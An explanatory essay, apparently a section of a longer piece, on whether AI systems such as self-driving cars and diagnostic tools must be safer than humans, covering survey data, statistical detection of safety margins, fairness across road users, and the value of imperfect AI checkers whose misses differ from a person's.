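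All of these answers are about hypothetical rides, and people may get used to real ones. But the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a recent survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it and 61% said they would be afraid to, despite Waymo's crash record.

Medical staff also want AI to make fewer errors than people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed the radiology department of a Danish hospital about low-risk diagnosis. Staff would accept errors in 11.3% of cases diagnosed by people but only 6.8% of those diagnosed by AI. People may want a different margin for a chatbot, because its errors range from a wrong date to dangerous medical advice.

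### Which reasons for a stricter standard hold up?

The number of decisions an AI makes isn't a good reason for a stricter standard, because the parity argument applies to it. Uncertainty is a much better one. Suppose a car really is 10% safer than the average driver. Over a distance in which human drivers would have caused *E* deaths, the car will cause about 0.9*E*, give or take a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9E}$. To show that the difference isn't luck, at the usual 95% level, we need roughly

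$$0.1E \ge 1.96\sqrt{0.9E}$$

so *E* must be at least 346. At the US rate, that takes about 29 billion miles, more than 100 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars have gone. A car that was 90% safer would probably show its advantage within a few hundred million miles. Regulators who ask for a large margin are therefore asking for a difference they can detect. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that each software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous. The possibility that every copy will share a new fault is a further reason to want some margin.

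Another good reason is that an average doesn't show who gets hurt. Goodall imagines a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians never agreed to take on more risk to make others safer. The British draft principles rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

Koopman (2024), an engineer who studies driverless car safety, argues that the cars must also avoid negligent driving, however good their average safety record is. A driver who runs a red light and kills somebody can't defend himself by proving that he crashes less often than other people, and the maker of a driverless car that does the same shouldn't be able to use that defence either. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether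 a human driver would have done better. That is a fair question about blame and what to fix, but it's a poor way to decide whether to allow the cars, because it ignores the crashes they avoided.

Drivers' belief that they are better than average is partly bias. No more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so the typical respondent can't be at the 76th percentile. But most drivers can be better than the *mean*. If nine drivers have one crash each in ten years and a tenth has 11, the mean is two, and the first nine are all better than that. They would be less safe in a car that crashed 10% less than the mean. That gives them a good reason not to buy the car, but not a good reason to stop the tenth driver, who would be safer in it, from buying one.

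People also react more strongly when a safety device causes harm itself. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If harm caused by the vaccine is as bad as harm from its not working, the preferred vaccine is almost twice as risky (2% against 1.01%). The preference makes sense only if the harm it causes is at least about 100 times as bad. A similar feeling may lead people to reject a car that kills a few passengers and saves many more.

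Regulators can't ignore such biases, because a backlash based on a mistake can still stop people from buying safer cars. But a stricter standard isn't the only remedy. The department's consultation cites DG Cities research that found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase support, and that emphasising the cars' own safety features worked better than pointing to human error.

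### An imperfect checker

An AI that checks a person's work doesn't need to be better than the person. Suppose each of them misses 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% (10% of 10%). If they always miss the same hazards, both miss 10% and the AI adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

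$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5%, so the AI removes a little under half of the misses.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* uses this reasoning to criticise LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models can spot dangers in a laboratory. The test's designers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. But if a researcher who catches 80% of hazards works with an AI that catches 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%, while the researcher alone misses 20%. For a tired researcher who catches only half, the share missed falls from 50% to 15%.

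These gains depend on the researcher continuing to look for hazards herself. With an AI that misses 30% of hazards, the first researcher does better than before only if she catches more than a third of those it misses. If she relies entirely on the AI, the share missed rises from 20% to 30%. The paper treats such deference as the most dangerous case, because the person and the AI then miss the same hazards.

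Real misses do differ to some extent. In a mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants and an AI disagreed on 319 readings:

| | Consultant wrong, AI right | AI wrong, consultant right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 157 | 66 |
| False alarm | 17 | 79 |

Always siding with the AI would have been right in 174 of the 319 disagreements, little better than chance. But treating a scan as suspicious if either the consultant or the AI flagged it would have caught the cancer in all 157 readings where the consultants missed it, while adding 79 false alarms to the consultants' own. The study must have used scans with far more cancers than usual. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, there would be many more false alarms for each extra cancer found, and readers who see mostly false alarms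 may start to ignore the correct ones.

Many doctors want AI that checks a specialist's work to be more accurate than this reasoning suggests it needs to be. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, which also covered dermatology and radiology, 64.1% of respondents wanted AI that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, while 80.1% wanted this of AI that supports a specialist's decision. They may fear that specialists will defer to it. If specialists keep looking for themselves, though, the AI's overall accuracy matters less than which cases it gets right. Suppose a specialist misses 10 of 100 cancers. An AI that finds only 60 of the 100, including eight of those 10, leaves two undetected. One that finds 90 but misses the same 10 as the specialist leaves all 10 undetected.
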